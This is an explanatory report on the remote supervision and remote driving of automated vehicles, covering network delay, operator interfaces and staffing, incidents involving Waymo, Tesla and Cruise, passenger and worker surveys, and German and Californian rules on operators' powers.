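A remote operator sees the road slightly late, and the vehicle receives each command slightly late. If these two delays total an assumed 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels about 1.3 m in that time at 10 mph and about 4 m at 30 mph. If the operator also takes an assumed one second to react, the vehicle travels 5.8 m at 10 mph and 17.4 m at 30 mph before it starts to brake. A driver on board needs time to react too, so the network delays add only the first 1.3 m or 4 m, but that can be enough for the vehicle to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped short of.

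Real delays can be longer. At May Mobility's worst reported delay of half a second, a vehicle would travel 6.7 m at 30 mph.

Delay matters less when the operator only advises the vehicle, but a path the operator draws on a screen may still become unusable if traffic moves before the vehicle follows it.

Other problems arise because the operator is not in the vehicle. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) reviews these problems before describing a test of a new interface with 14 people who had worked in remote operation. Remote operators can't feel the vehicle accelerate or tilt, and often can't hear what is around it. They find it hard to judge speed and depth from video, and if the video becomes unreliable, they may be unable to drive at all.

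Even good video can show too little of a vehicle's surroundings. Six of the 14 participants wanted a view all around the vehicle, particularly behind it, for manoeuvres such as U-turns. Three cautioned that operators may miss a warning at the edge of the screen because the video takes up so much of their attention.

An operator who has just connected also doesn't know what happened earlier. The vehicle may have passed a roadworks sign that is no longer in view. Tener and Lanir therefore put the current road rules and recent signs at the top of the screen, which one participant found "super useful". They did not measure how long operators took to understand a scene, so the study doesn't show how much this display helped.

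Advising a vehicle instead of driving it solves only some of these problems. An adviser doesn't need quick reactions or a feel for the brakes, but still has to see the right object and understand it.

### What the experiments measured

Tener and Lanir built a click-through prototype of a tablet interface from 175 screens. The operator chooses commands such as "bypass from left" or "progress slowly", and the vehicle works out the steering and braking. Of the 14 participants, 12 had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop remote-operation systems.

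In video calls of about 90 minutes, the participants dealt with three situations: police blocking the road, an obstacle such as a fallen tree, and a junction with heavy traffic. They thought aloud, tried more than one command for each situation, and then filled in questionnaires.

Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a vehicle with commands was realistic and desirable. Four of the 13 added that it depended on the situation, and one estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten. On a usability scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), the interface scored 2.78, almost the same as the average of 2.82 from 21 earlier studies of other systems. It did worse on information quality, scoring 3.46 against an average of 3.02.

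The busy junction caused the most disagreement. Four participants would rather have used a steering wheel and pedals there. One said she would want to be able to swerve as well as stop if a motorcycle entered the junction. Others were unsure whether "progress slowly" would move the vehicle a fixed distance or keep it moving until they told it to stop.

The participants' preference for a wheel is a reason to take remote driving seriously, but it doesn't show that they would have driven well. Several had learned to operate vehicles with a wheel and pedals, and Tener and Lanir acknowledge that participants tended to prefer systems they knew. The prototype used still images, so they could not judge how fast other traffic was moving. It had no network delay, and a wrong command could not cause a crash.

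Tener and Lanir argue that giving a vehicle commands should be safer than driving it remotely, because the automated system handles the steering and braking. They cite crash rates of 0.41 per million miles for Waymo's vehicles and 2.78 for human drivers. These figures are weak support because most of Waymo's miles are ordinary driving, whereas vehicles often request help when they meet something they can't handle. Tener and Lanir leave a direct comparison of the two methods, with the same situations and untrained users, to a later study.

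Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, studied what should be on the operator's screen. They asked nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, to rate 57 kinds of information at each stage of a session. Five imagined driving the vehicle and four imagined assisting it. Another 36 people then tried the resulting design online by clicking on photographs to guide a vehicle along about 50 m of an American street. This test involved no actual driving and no other moving traffic.

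Their survey of earlier research lists eight studies of operators' screens, five on remote driving and three on remote assistance. Only one study had people drive a physical vehicle, which was a miniature, and its 16 participants had no experience of remote operation. All three assistance studies, including Tener and Lanir's, used click-through prototypes. These studies are useful for designing screens, but they can't show which method causes fewer crashes.

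Wolf and Diermeyer cite a McKinsey survey of about 1,500 car owners in China, Germany and the US, who considered remote driving better than autonomous driving in several respects, including safety. The screen studies provide no evidence that these opinions are right.

### How many vehicles can one operator help?

In the framework from Wolf and colleagues, a remote operator handles one vehicle at a time, while a separate fleet manager monitors many vehicles and passes any that need help to an operator. The roles are separate because understanding one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention to combine with watching a fleet, though one person might do both jobs for a very small fleet. Wolf and colleagues doubt that the fleet manager would know enough about any one vehicle to order it to stop.

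Tener and Lanir hope that an operator could give one vehicle a command and help another while the first carries it out. But they also say the operator must watch the first vehicle until it has finished, in which case commands may save little time.

A fleet company can still have far more vehicles than operators, because most vehicles don't need help at any given moment. Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles on the road, and each needs one minute of help an hour. These figures are assumptions, not Waymo's actual demand. Helping them would keep an average of 50 operators busy, or 150 if requests tripled. The company would need more operators than the average, because requests don't arrive evenly.

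If the company has 70 operators on duty, about as many as Waymo has, they can easily handle normal demand. When requests triple, 3,000 moving vehicles would make 150 a minute, but the operators can handle only 70. The queue grows until so many vehicles are stuck that the rest make only 70 requests a minute. By then 1,400 vehicles are moving, 1,600 are waiting or being helped, and each request takes about 23 minutes, including the wait.

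The calculation assumes that no vehicle stops waiting and continues by itself, so a real queue could be shorter. But it shows how quickly a fleet can jam if all its vehicles have the same problem.

### Too few people: the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles can treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote operator first, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

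The company described what went wrong in a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026). The city's emergency services gave their side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are out, but Waymo's vehicles have no notable trouble with them |
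| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the electricity substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
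| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city does not say what happened to the patient.

Waymo's vehicles logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 23:00. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it manually. Waymo warns that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many vehicles were waiting for an operator, and it doesn't show how long each one waited.

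The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks the real numbers were higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

The two accounts also differ on how often emergency workers had to move the cars. Waymo was aware of two cases, while the city documented at least four. At a hearing three weeks after the power cut, a company representative had said only that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

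The hotline for emergency services was overwhelmed too. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline's limits should not have surprised Waymo, because in a similar but smaller incident in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and the hotline. That makes this mainly a staffing failure, since the operators had the power to tell a waiting vehicle to go but were too few to do it promptly.

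More operators or fewer requests would have helped, and Waymo has mostly worked on reducing requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there request fewer confirmations, and an alert warns staff if requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Requesting fewer confirmations should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in the conditions for which Waymo introduced them. The safety of this approach therefore depends on how well the vehicles judge a junction with dark signals by themselves.

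### Too much authority: a school bus and three crashes

An operator can have too much authority even when the company says its operators only advise. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, and Texas law required traffic to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

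An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. Another car passed before the operator wrongly answered "No" to the Waymo's prompt about the bus's signals. The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

It was daylight and the weather was clear, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. But the NTSB doesn't say in its account which images the operator saw, how clear they were or how long the operator looked at them. The passing cars may have made the bus's signals seem off, though that is speculation. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

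In the January case, the vehicle stopped correctly and then relied on a person who was wrong, but Waymo's software had already caused trouble with school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo failed to remain stopped for a bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

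That means the failure came from the operator having too much authority in practice, whatever their formal role. The car was safe where it was, and because the taxi was empty, waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. Waymo could have required a second person to confirm any answer that would send a vehicle past a possible school bus.

The case also counts against Tener and Lanir's proposed rule. They would let an operator overrule the vehicle when the obstacle is "logical", such as a shadow or a solid line it may not cross, but not when it is physical, such as a wall. A school bus in another lane doesn't physically block the road, so the operator could presumably send the vehicle past it, even though a child might be about to cross.

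The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It is not yet public whether a remote operator was involved.

Tesla's crashes involved more direct control. Its reports to NHTSA describe three in which a remote operator was moving the car:

- **Austin, July 2025.** The car had stopped at the side of a street and would not go on, so the safety monitor on board requested help. The operator took over, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla recorded a minor injury that did not require hospital treatment.
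- **Austin, January 2026.** The safety monitor requested help with navigation. The operator took over once the car had stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The crash scraped the front left of the car, according to a copy of the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).
- **Houston, May 2026.** The car needed help to get out of a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope, and as the operator tried to recover it, it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was injured.

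In both Austin crashes, the car carried a safety monitor and no passengers. The published descriptions don't indicate whether the monitor tried to stop the car.

Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving probably reduced the damage, but it didn't prevent the crashes. In the two Austin crashes, it seems more likely that the operators misjudged the car's position or speed, or couldn't see enough, than that network delay alone was the cause. The fence and the barricade weren't moving, and the operator had started from a standstill each time. In Houston, Tesla called the stump "hidden", which suggests a problem with the view, though a driver in the car might have missed it too.

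In all three cases, the operator seems to have had more authority than their view of the scene justified. A system that could still brake for a fence while a person steered might have prevented at least the first crash.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because companies don't file crash reports for interventions that go well. Whether three crashes is a terrible record or a good one depends on how often Tesla's operators drive remotely, which Tesla doesn't publish.

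The reports may not identify every crash that happened under remote driving. The Houston crash was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. In the January report, Tesla entered "None" in the same field, although it wrote in the description that an operator had taken control. Outsiders relying on that field could not have known that a person was driving until Tesla released its crash descriptions in 2026.

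### Too little authority: vehicles that nobody could move or hold still

Clear cases of an operator having too little authority are harder to find, because the records rarely show what the operator tried to do. The car at the San Francisco substation may be one. Firefighters had to move it at about 14:20, well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of operators is a less likely explanation here than for the delayed ambulance. But it isn't clear from the city's filing whether anyone first asked Waymo to move the car remotely.

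SFMTA says that when a car is in the fire department's way, firefighters usually try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't reposition the car remotely, the company may release it for a firefighter to drive. A remote operator who could drive might spare firefighters from having to move the car themselves.

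Extra authority would not have helped the dispatchers who were on hold, because nobody was free to use it. As of February 2026, nobody had used Waymo's 2 mph tool outside training, so it played no part in the power cut.

Sometimes helping one car isn't enough to clear a street. Stanford CIS, a Stanford Law School centre that studies technology, noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other. Someone might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if operators help each car separately. The company would then need someone who can see the whole street and has the authority to direct several cars. The fleet manager described by Wolf and colleagues has the wider view, but leaves the driving decisions for each car to a remote operator.

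On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise later recalled its vehicles because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

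At 7 mph, a car travels 20 feet in about two seconds. Even if the taxi took two or three times as long because it started from rest, an operator connected at the moment of impact would barely have had time to understand the video, let alone order a stop. An operator's power to stop the car would therefore probably not have been enough. The software would have had to keep the car still until a person had checked that it was safe to move.

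In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an operator in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

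## What do passengers, workers and emergency services want from remote operation?

People seem to find a remote operator reassuring, but much less so than a person in the vehicle. Surveys conflict on whether people would rather have a remote human or an automated system drive them. Remote drivers say their work is tiring and worry about being blamed for technical failures. Emergency services want a company contact who answers at once, and procedures that are the same for every company's vehicles.

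### Would people ride with a remote operator?

The largest survey on this question is the European Commission's Eurobarometer of September 2019. Interviewers visited 27,565 people aged 15 or over in their homes across the European Union and asked how comfortable they would feel travelling in a fully automated vehicle if a human operator supervised it from inside, supervised it remotely, or did not supervise it at all. Kaszas and Roberts (2023) analysed the answers in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*.

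| Supervision | Totally or fairly comfortable | Not very comfortable | Not at all comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the vehicle | 70% | 14% | 13% |
| Remote operator | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| No operator | 22% | 26% | 49% |

A remote operator raises comfort by about 15 points compared with no operator, while an operator on board raises it by 48. This is fairly good evidence that remote supervision makes people more willing to trust an automated vehicle, but respondents were imagining the journey, and few Europeans had seen a driverless taxi in 2019. The question also didn't define "supervision". Respondents may have pictured someone who could steer or someone who could only watch, so the answers don't show which powers people find reassuring.

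Men were more comfortable than women in all three cases, and the gap grew as supervision decreased. People who disliked sharing data with private companies were much less comfortable than others with a remote operator, but about as comfortable with one on board. This difference was even larger when there was no operator at all, so dislike of being watched by a stranger through a camera may have contributed but can't fully explain it.

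McKinsey, a consultancy, reports a stronger preference for remote human drivers. In its short page *Remote driving gains traction*, 58% of car owners prefer remote driving to autonomous driving. According to its fuller article, *Are consumers ready for remote driving?*, that figure excludes the third of the roughly 1,500 respondents who had no preference. About 39% of all respondents therefore preferred remote driving, and about 28% preferred autonomous driving.

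The article is about whether carmakers could sell remote driving as a service. Its examples include finding a parking space and taking a car to the garage, neither of which requires the owner to be in the car. Someone who would let a remote driver park their empty car might not want to ride across a city with one driving.

German survey results suggest, by contrast, that people are less open to remotely driven vehicles than to self-driving ones. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,005 people aged 16 or over in July and August 2024. Its *Knapp die Hälfte der Deutschen steht ferngelenkten Fahrzeugen offen gegenüber* (2025) reported that 46% could in principle imagine riding in a remotely driven vehicle. Bitkom's *Autonome Verkehrsmittel* (2024), which appears to draw on the same survey, reported that 65% could imagine using a self-driving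 taxi and 62% an automated private car.

Bitkom promotes remote driving, so it had little reason to understate support for it. But it didn't ask people to choose between the two, and 47% had never heard of remote driving, which may have made them cautious. Opinions also change quickly. In 2025, Bitkom found that only 56% would use an automated taxi, a fall too large for sampling error alone to explain.

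The McKinsey and Bitkom results could both be right, because McKinsey surveyed car owners in three countries and Bitkom surveyed the general public in one. Neither shows that passengers in general would prefer a remote driver. The Eurobarometer result is more useful for a service like Waymo's, because it concerns a person supervising an automated system rather than driving in its place.

### What remote drivers say about the job

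For the University of Oxford study *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 16 working remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four remote operators. Most of the 16 worked in Germany or the US, and all had driven remotely on real roads.

Eleven of the 16 drivers found the work more stressful than being a safety driver, who sits in an automated vehicle and takes over if necessary, and none found it less stressful. One driver estimated that it took ten times the effort. Long or difficult sessions could cause headaches, eye strain and back pain, and one driver thought nobody should do more than three two-hour sessions a day. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, but they only advise their lorries, so the same limit may not suit them.

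The drivers also worried about blame. One said that in the US, if a component failed and the car ran someone over, "I'll be the one going to jail", and believed the law was different in the European Union. This is the driver's own understanding of the law, but the complaint seems fair, because a person can't reasonably be held responsible for a car that has stopped responding to them.

When the network fails, the vehicle can stop itself, but the remote driver may still feel "completely disempowered" until the connection returns. One driver found it helpful to have a separate telephone link for speaking to passengers or police in the meantime. Mostly, the drivers wanted to sense more of what was happening, through wider views, better sound and some physical feedback from the vehicle. These changes would make it easier for them to use the authority they already have.

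Interviewees liked some things about remote operation. An office is more comfortable than a cab, and they said women felt safer there because passengers couldn't threaten them. Operators can also take a break without finding a parking space, because another driver can take over. However, one interviewee couldn't imagine wanting to swap in the middle of a drive, because it takes time to get one's bearings.

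Hardin and colleagues recruited people who were still doing the job, so they probably missed anyone who had left because of the stress. Their findings also provide little evidence about operators who only respond to requests sent by a vehicle and may have to judge a street they have never seen.

### Paid drivers and their unions

People who drive for a living have different concerns. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues interviewed four lorry drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. The 30- to 70-minute interviews covered the drivers' work and views on automation, but not remote operation specifically.

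The lorry drivers worried most about their livelihoods. The Uber and Lyft drivers were mostly students earning extra money, and one couldn't wait for cars to drive themselves. Though one Uber driver said that driving full time would be "an unimaginable hell", all nine rejected the claim, which the team took from an earlier study of experts, that losing driving jobs could be good because the work is unsatisfying and unhealthy.

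One lorry driver wanted to know who would be accountable for an automated vehicle's mistakes. Another was angry that people who had never been in a lorry made the rules. Drivers also pointed out that they do more than drive. For example, if one passenger threatens another, a driver can step in or call the police, while a remote operator can call the police but can't step in.

Almost all of the nine drivers thought automation was at least ten years away, but driverless taxis and lorries came sooner. Dubljević and colleagues say that none of the drivers had seriously considered another career, though they also quote an Uber driver who "definitely" had other plans. Nine people from two very different groups can't show what drivers in general think, but the lorry drivers' fear for their jobs is easy to understand.

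Remote operation will not create enough work to replace many of the driving jobs lost to automation, because one Waymo operator covers dozens of vehicles, whereas an ordinary taxi needs a driver whenever it is working.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many US lorry drivers, have campaigned to keep a person on board. They backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator inside heavy automated vehicles, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A remote operator, whatever their authority, would not have met that requirement. The union's position may not reflect what individual drivers want. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but a person in the cab can also do things that a remote operator can't, such as putting out warning triangles after a breakdown.

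### Does it matter if the operator is overseas?

Critics of Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines raise concerns about licensing, local knowledge, security and jobs. Waymo mainly replies that these operators give guidance and do not drive. It adds that it supervises and tests them, and that a US team handles emergencies.

Waymo accepts a Philippine licence from these operators. That licence shows that they learned to drive under Philippine rules, which may not cover what Texas requires when a school bus stops. But the operator in Austin's January school-bus case was in Michigan, so a test on each city's rules would address the problem better than requiring a US licence.

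The remote drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed considered it essential to know the streets, including difficult junctions and places with a poor connection. This is a good argument for keeping remote drivers near the roads they drive on. It is a weaker argument against Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, because Waymo's operators take requests from any vehicle, and someone in Arizona may know no more about a street in Atlanta than someone in Manila does.

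**Security.** With more sites and contractors, there are more operator accounts to protect from attackers. US authorities would also find it harder to inspect a foreign site or prosecute someone there. However, attackers can steal passwords from operators based in the US too.

Distance also adds delay. Manila is about 11,000 km from San Francisco, and light in an optical fibre takes at least 0.055 seconds to travel that far, or 0.11 seconds there and back. Earlier research cited by Hardin and colleagues found that a remote driver's workload can rise sharply once the total delay exceeds 0.15 seconds. Distance alone would account for most of that, before any delay from the cameras or the mobile network. This is a strong objection to driving remotely from overseas, but not to giving advice from there.

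If 35 of the 70 operators on duty are in the Philippines, covering their posts around the clock takes about 150 people working 40-hour weeks. Moving those jobs to the US would help the people hired, but would do little for drivers who lose work to more than 3,000 automated taxis.

### Who wakes a sleeping passenger?

In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute Waymo ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote operator repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

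Emergency crews in Austin use the term "sleepers" for calls about passengers asleep in robotaxis. They had 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of the passengers needed to go to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not give its own figure. It is impossible to say how often passengers fall asleep without knowing the number of late-night trips.

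Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's ambulance service, told the city council that calls about unresponsive passengers were "very resource-heavy". If the remote operator can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. A taxi driver would usually shake the passenger to check.

Operators need a better way to check on the passenger, such as a camera or sensor that detects breathing. More authority over the steering wouldn't help here. If the passenger is clearly breathing normally, the company could send its own staff to wake them. Companies already pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. If the operator still can't tell whether the passenger needs help, calling 911 seems right, because about three of the 99 passengers needed a hospital and a delay might have harmed them.

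Companies should have expected this problem, since self-driving cars appeal to people who have been drinking. Newcastle University (2024) reported that researchers studying remote driving as a backup for Level 4 vehicles recommended further work on such vehicles as a "designated driver".

Remote staff can also help in a medical emergency. When a passenger gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, the vehicle detected unusual activity, and a remote operator checked on her and contacted 911. Kasendar said the response to his nap made him more likely to use Waymo, but he did not pay for the fire crew. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the industry, and that companies have less reason to fix a problem when someone else deals with it.

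### What emergency crews ask for

Emergency crews at a scene need to reach the company quickly, but San Francisco's dispatchers often could not during the power cut. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants companies to agree on a single way to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact its remote staff, because his crews can't look up each company's procedure during a four-minute response.

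A standard procedure would also help emergency crews when the remote operator can't. A firefighter beside the car can see a hose or an injured person that the cameras may miss, and a control on the vehicle would still work if the network failed. But anyone who learned how to use the control could stop a taxi and open its doors, including someone who wanted to rob the passenger. Companies could restrict the control with a code or key for emergency crews, but crews would then have to carry the code or key and remember how to use it.

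Federal regulators at NHTSA raised similar concerns in July 2026, when they wrote to companies about automated vehicles that had driven through emergency scenes, failed to respond to flares and cones, and obstructed ambulances, the Los Angeles Times reported. Texas will go further by requiring companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). To meet the crews' requests, a plan would need to set a time limit for answering the phone, including when many vehicles are stuck at once.

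## What powers do regulators allow remote operators to have?

In Germany, a remote operator who assists an automated vehicle may approve a manoeuvre, specify one or shut the vehicle down, but the vehicle must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. California lets remote operators advise a vehicle or drive it, and its testing rules require both kinds of operator to be able to stop it. Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, but the government does not plan to apply it in full until the second half of 2027.

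The table compares the main roles. "No rule" means the provisions on that role set no limit. In German law, a vehicle's keeper is the person or company that runs it at their own expense, usually the fleet company for a driverless taxi. In California, the manufacturer is the company that builds or installs the automated driving system. A firm such as Waymo is both manufacturer and fleet company.

| Role | Powers | Qualifications | Location | Response time | Vehicles per person | Who answers for harm |
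|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | Approve or specify a manoeuvre, shut the vehicle down | Technical qualification (2022 regulation) | No rule in the Act | At once, if the vehicle signals that it needs shutting down | No number in the Act | The keeper, even without fault; the supervisor, if at fault |
| Germany: remote driver | Steer, brake and accelerate | Age 21, three years' licence, medical fitness, training | Germany | Total delay of 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed | One | The keeper, even without fault; the remote driver, as driver |
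| California testing: remote assistant | Advise, set new goals, stop the vehicle | Licence, training for each type of request | No rule | 30 seconds for the company to answer emergency services | No number; the company explains its staffing | The manufacturer receives traffic notices and must have $5 million in cover |
| California testing: remote driver | Do all or part of the driving, stop the vehicle | State permit, three years' licence, good record, training | No rule | As above; no limit on network delay | No number | The manufacturer must have $5 million in cover |
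| Britain: licensed operator (a company) | Detect and deal with problems during a journey | Good repute, money and competence | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | The vehicle's insurer pays victims first |

### Germany: the vehicle proposes and a person approves

Until 2021, German law allowed companies to test driverless vehicles but not to run them as a regular service. The government sought to change this with its bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. Under the amended Act, a *technical supervisor* takes over some of a driver's duties, usually from a control centre, but does not have to watch the vehicle all the time.

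For a driverless taxi that can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, sections 1e and 1f of the Act require these steps:

1. The taxi recognises that it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, and brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
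4. The taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If the vehicle can't handle a situation for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle must still check. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, section 1e forbids the vehicle to carry it out and requires it to enter a minimal risk condition instead. The supervisor never steers, and *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper on the reform by the consultancy Rödl & Partner, points out that the vehicle plans and performs all the driving itself.

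A supervisor can therefore let a taxi cross a line that it wouldn't otherwise cross, but can't make it drive at someone it has detected. This division is sensible because people are good at recognising when a rule doesn't fit the situation, and a vehicle beside the lorry has a better view of the road than a person with a video feed. But the safeguard fails if the vehicle doesn't detect the danger, as the Austin school-bus case suggests.

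The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it must then find somewhere to stop. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, the parliamentary committee that amended the bill defined the minimal risk condition as a standstill in as safe a place as possible. This is stricter than SAE's definition, but it lets the vehicle keep moving after a person has ordered it to stop. That could be disastrous if someone were trapped underneath, as in the Cruise crash of 2023, unless the vehicle recognised this.

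Most duties fall on the keeper. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, criticised the Act for imposing duties that a private owner could hardly meet, and thought lawmakers mainly had commercial keepers in mind. As with any car, the keeper is also liable for harm even when not at fault. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag calls the technical supervisor a new subject of liability. The keeper must insure the supervisor as well, so that a victim's compensation doesn't depend on the supervisor's own money.

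The regulation that implements the Act also sets requirements for supervisors, according to the text on Verkehrslexikon, a German traffic-law site. The original 2022 version required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Such a qualification may help a supervisor interpret a vehicle's data, but it seems less useful for deciding whether a lorry driver is about to step into the road. Practice with difficult traffic scenes would probably help more with that judgement.

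Companies have asked for lighter duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, because vehicles constantly check themselves and already undergo other inspections. Bitkom also sees no need for a physical test drive in the pre-departure check. Its argument is reasonable for parts that the vehicle can test reliably, but a self-check can't reliably find faults in its own software.

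### Germany: driving from a distance

Remote driving has been legal in Germany since 1 December 2025 under a separate regulation, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). The regulation makes the remote operator the legal driver whenever they are steering the vehicle or should be, even if they are reading a message instead.

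The remote driver must:

- be at least 21 and have held a licence for that class of vehicle from the EU, the European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years without a break;
- work for the vehicle's keeper under an employment contract;
- be in Germany, along with the control desk;
- meet the medical standard for drivers who carry passengers;
- have no more than three penalty points;
- drive only one vehicle at a time, observe the rules on driving and rest periods, and carry no dangerous goods.

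These conditions would rule out remote driving by overseas contractors, but not necessarily an arrangement like Waymo's in the Philippines, because the operators there only advise the vehicle.

The rule on delay is unusually precise. The time for the picture to reach the screen plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle should total no more than 0.2 seconds. If the delay is longer, the equipment calculates a lower maximum speed:

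*adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds*

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.78 metres during a 0.2-second delay before the driver's command takes effect. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h, which keeps that distance the same. The lower speed also shortens the braking distance by about a third, so the rule more than makes up for the extra delay.

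Motional's reported delays add up to 0.38 seconds. If these are the same delays that the German rule measures, its formula would reduce 50 km/h to about 26 km/h. Motional doesn't drive its vehicles remotely, but the comparison suggests that a company can't assume an ordinary connection is good enough for remote driving at city speeds.

The control desk must also show the estimated stopping distance, including the distance the vehicle covers during the delay. Training covers the effects of delay, simulator-type sickness, and how to see a situation as passengers and other road users would.

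A remote driver has far more direct control than a technical supervisor. The German government has limited the risk by restricting who may drive remotely, where and how fast, but it has not required the vehicle to refuse a dangerous steering command. In that respect it treats a remote driver much like a driver on board, who can also make a fatal mistake.

The regulation expires on 30 November 2030. Each keeper must arrange independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers. Interim reports are due every year, and the final report is due 36 months after a vehicle's registration. For vehicles registered after November 2027, the final report will come too late for a decision on extending the regulation, so the government will have to rely on the interim reports.

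Industry broadly supported remote driving when the transport ministry circulated a draft regulation in 2024. The carmakers' association, VDA, welcomed the draft. The freight association, DSLV, called remotely driven vehicles a bridge technology in its entry in parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Entwurf einer Straßenverkehr-Fernlenkverordnung*, 2024).

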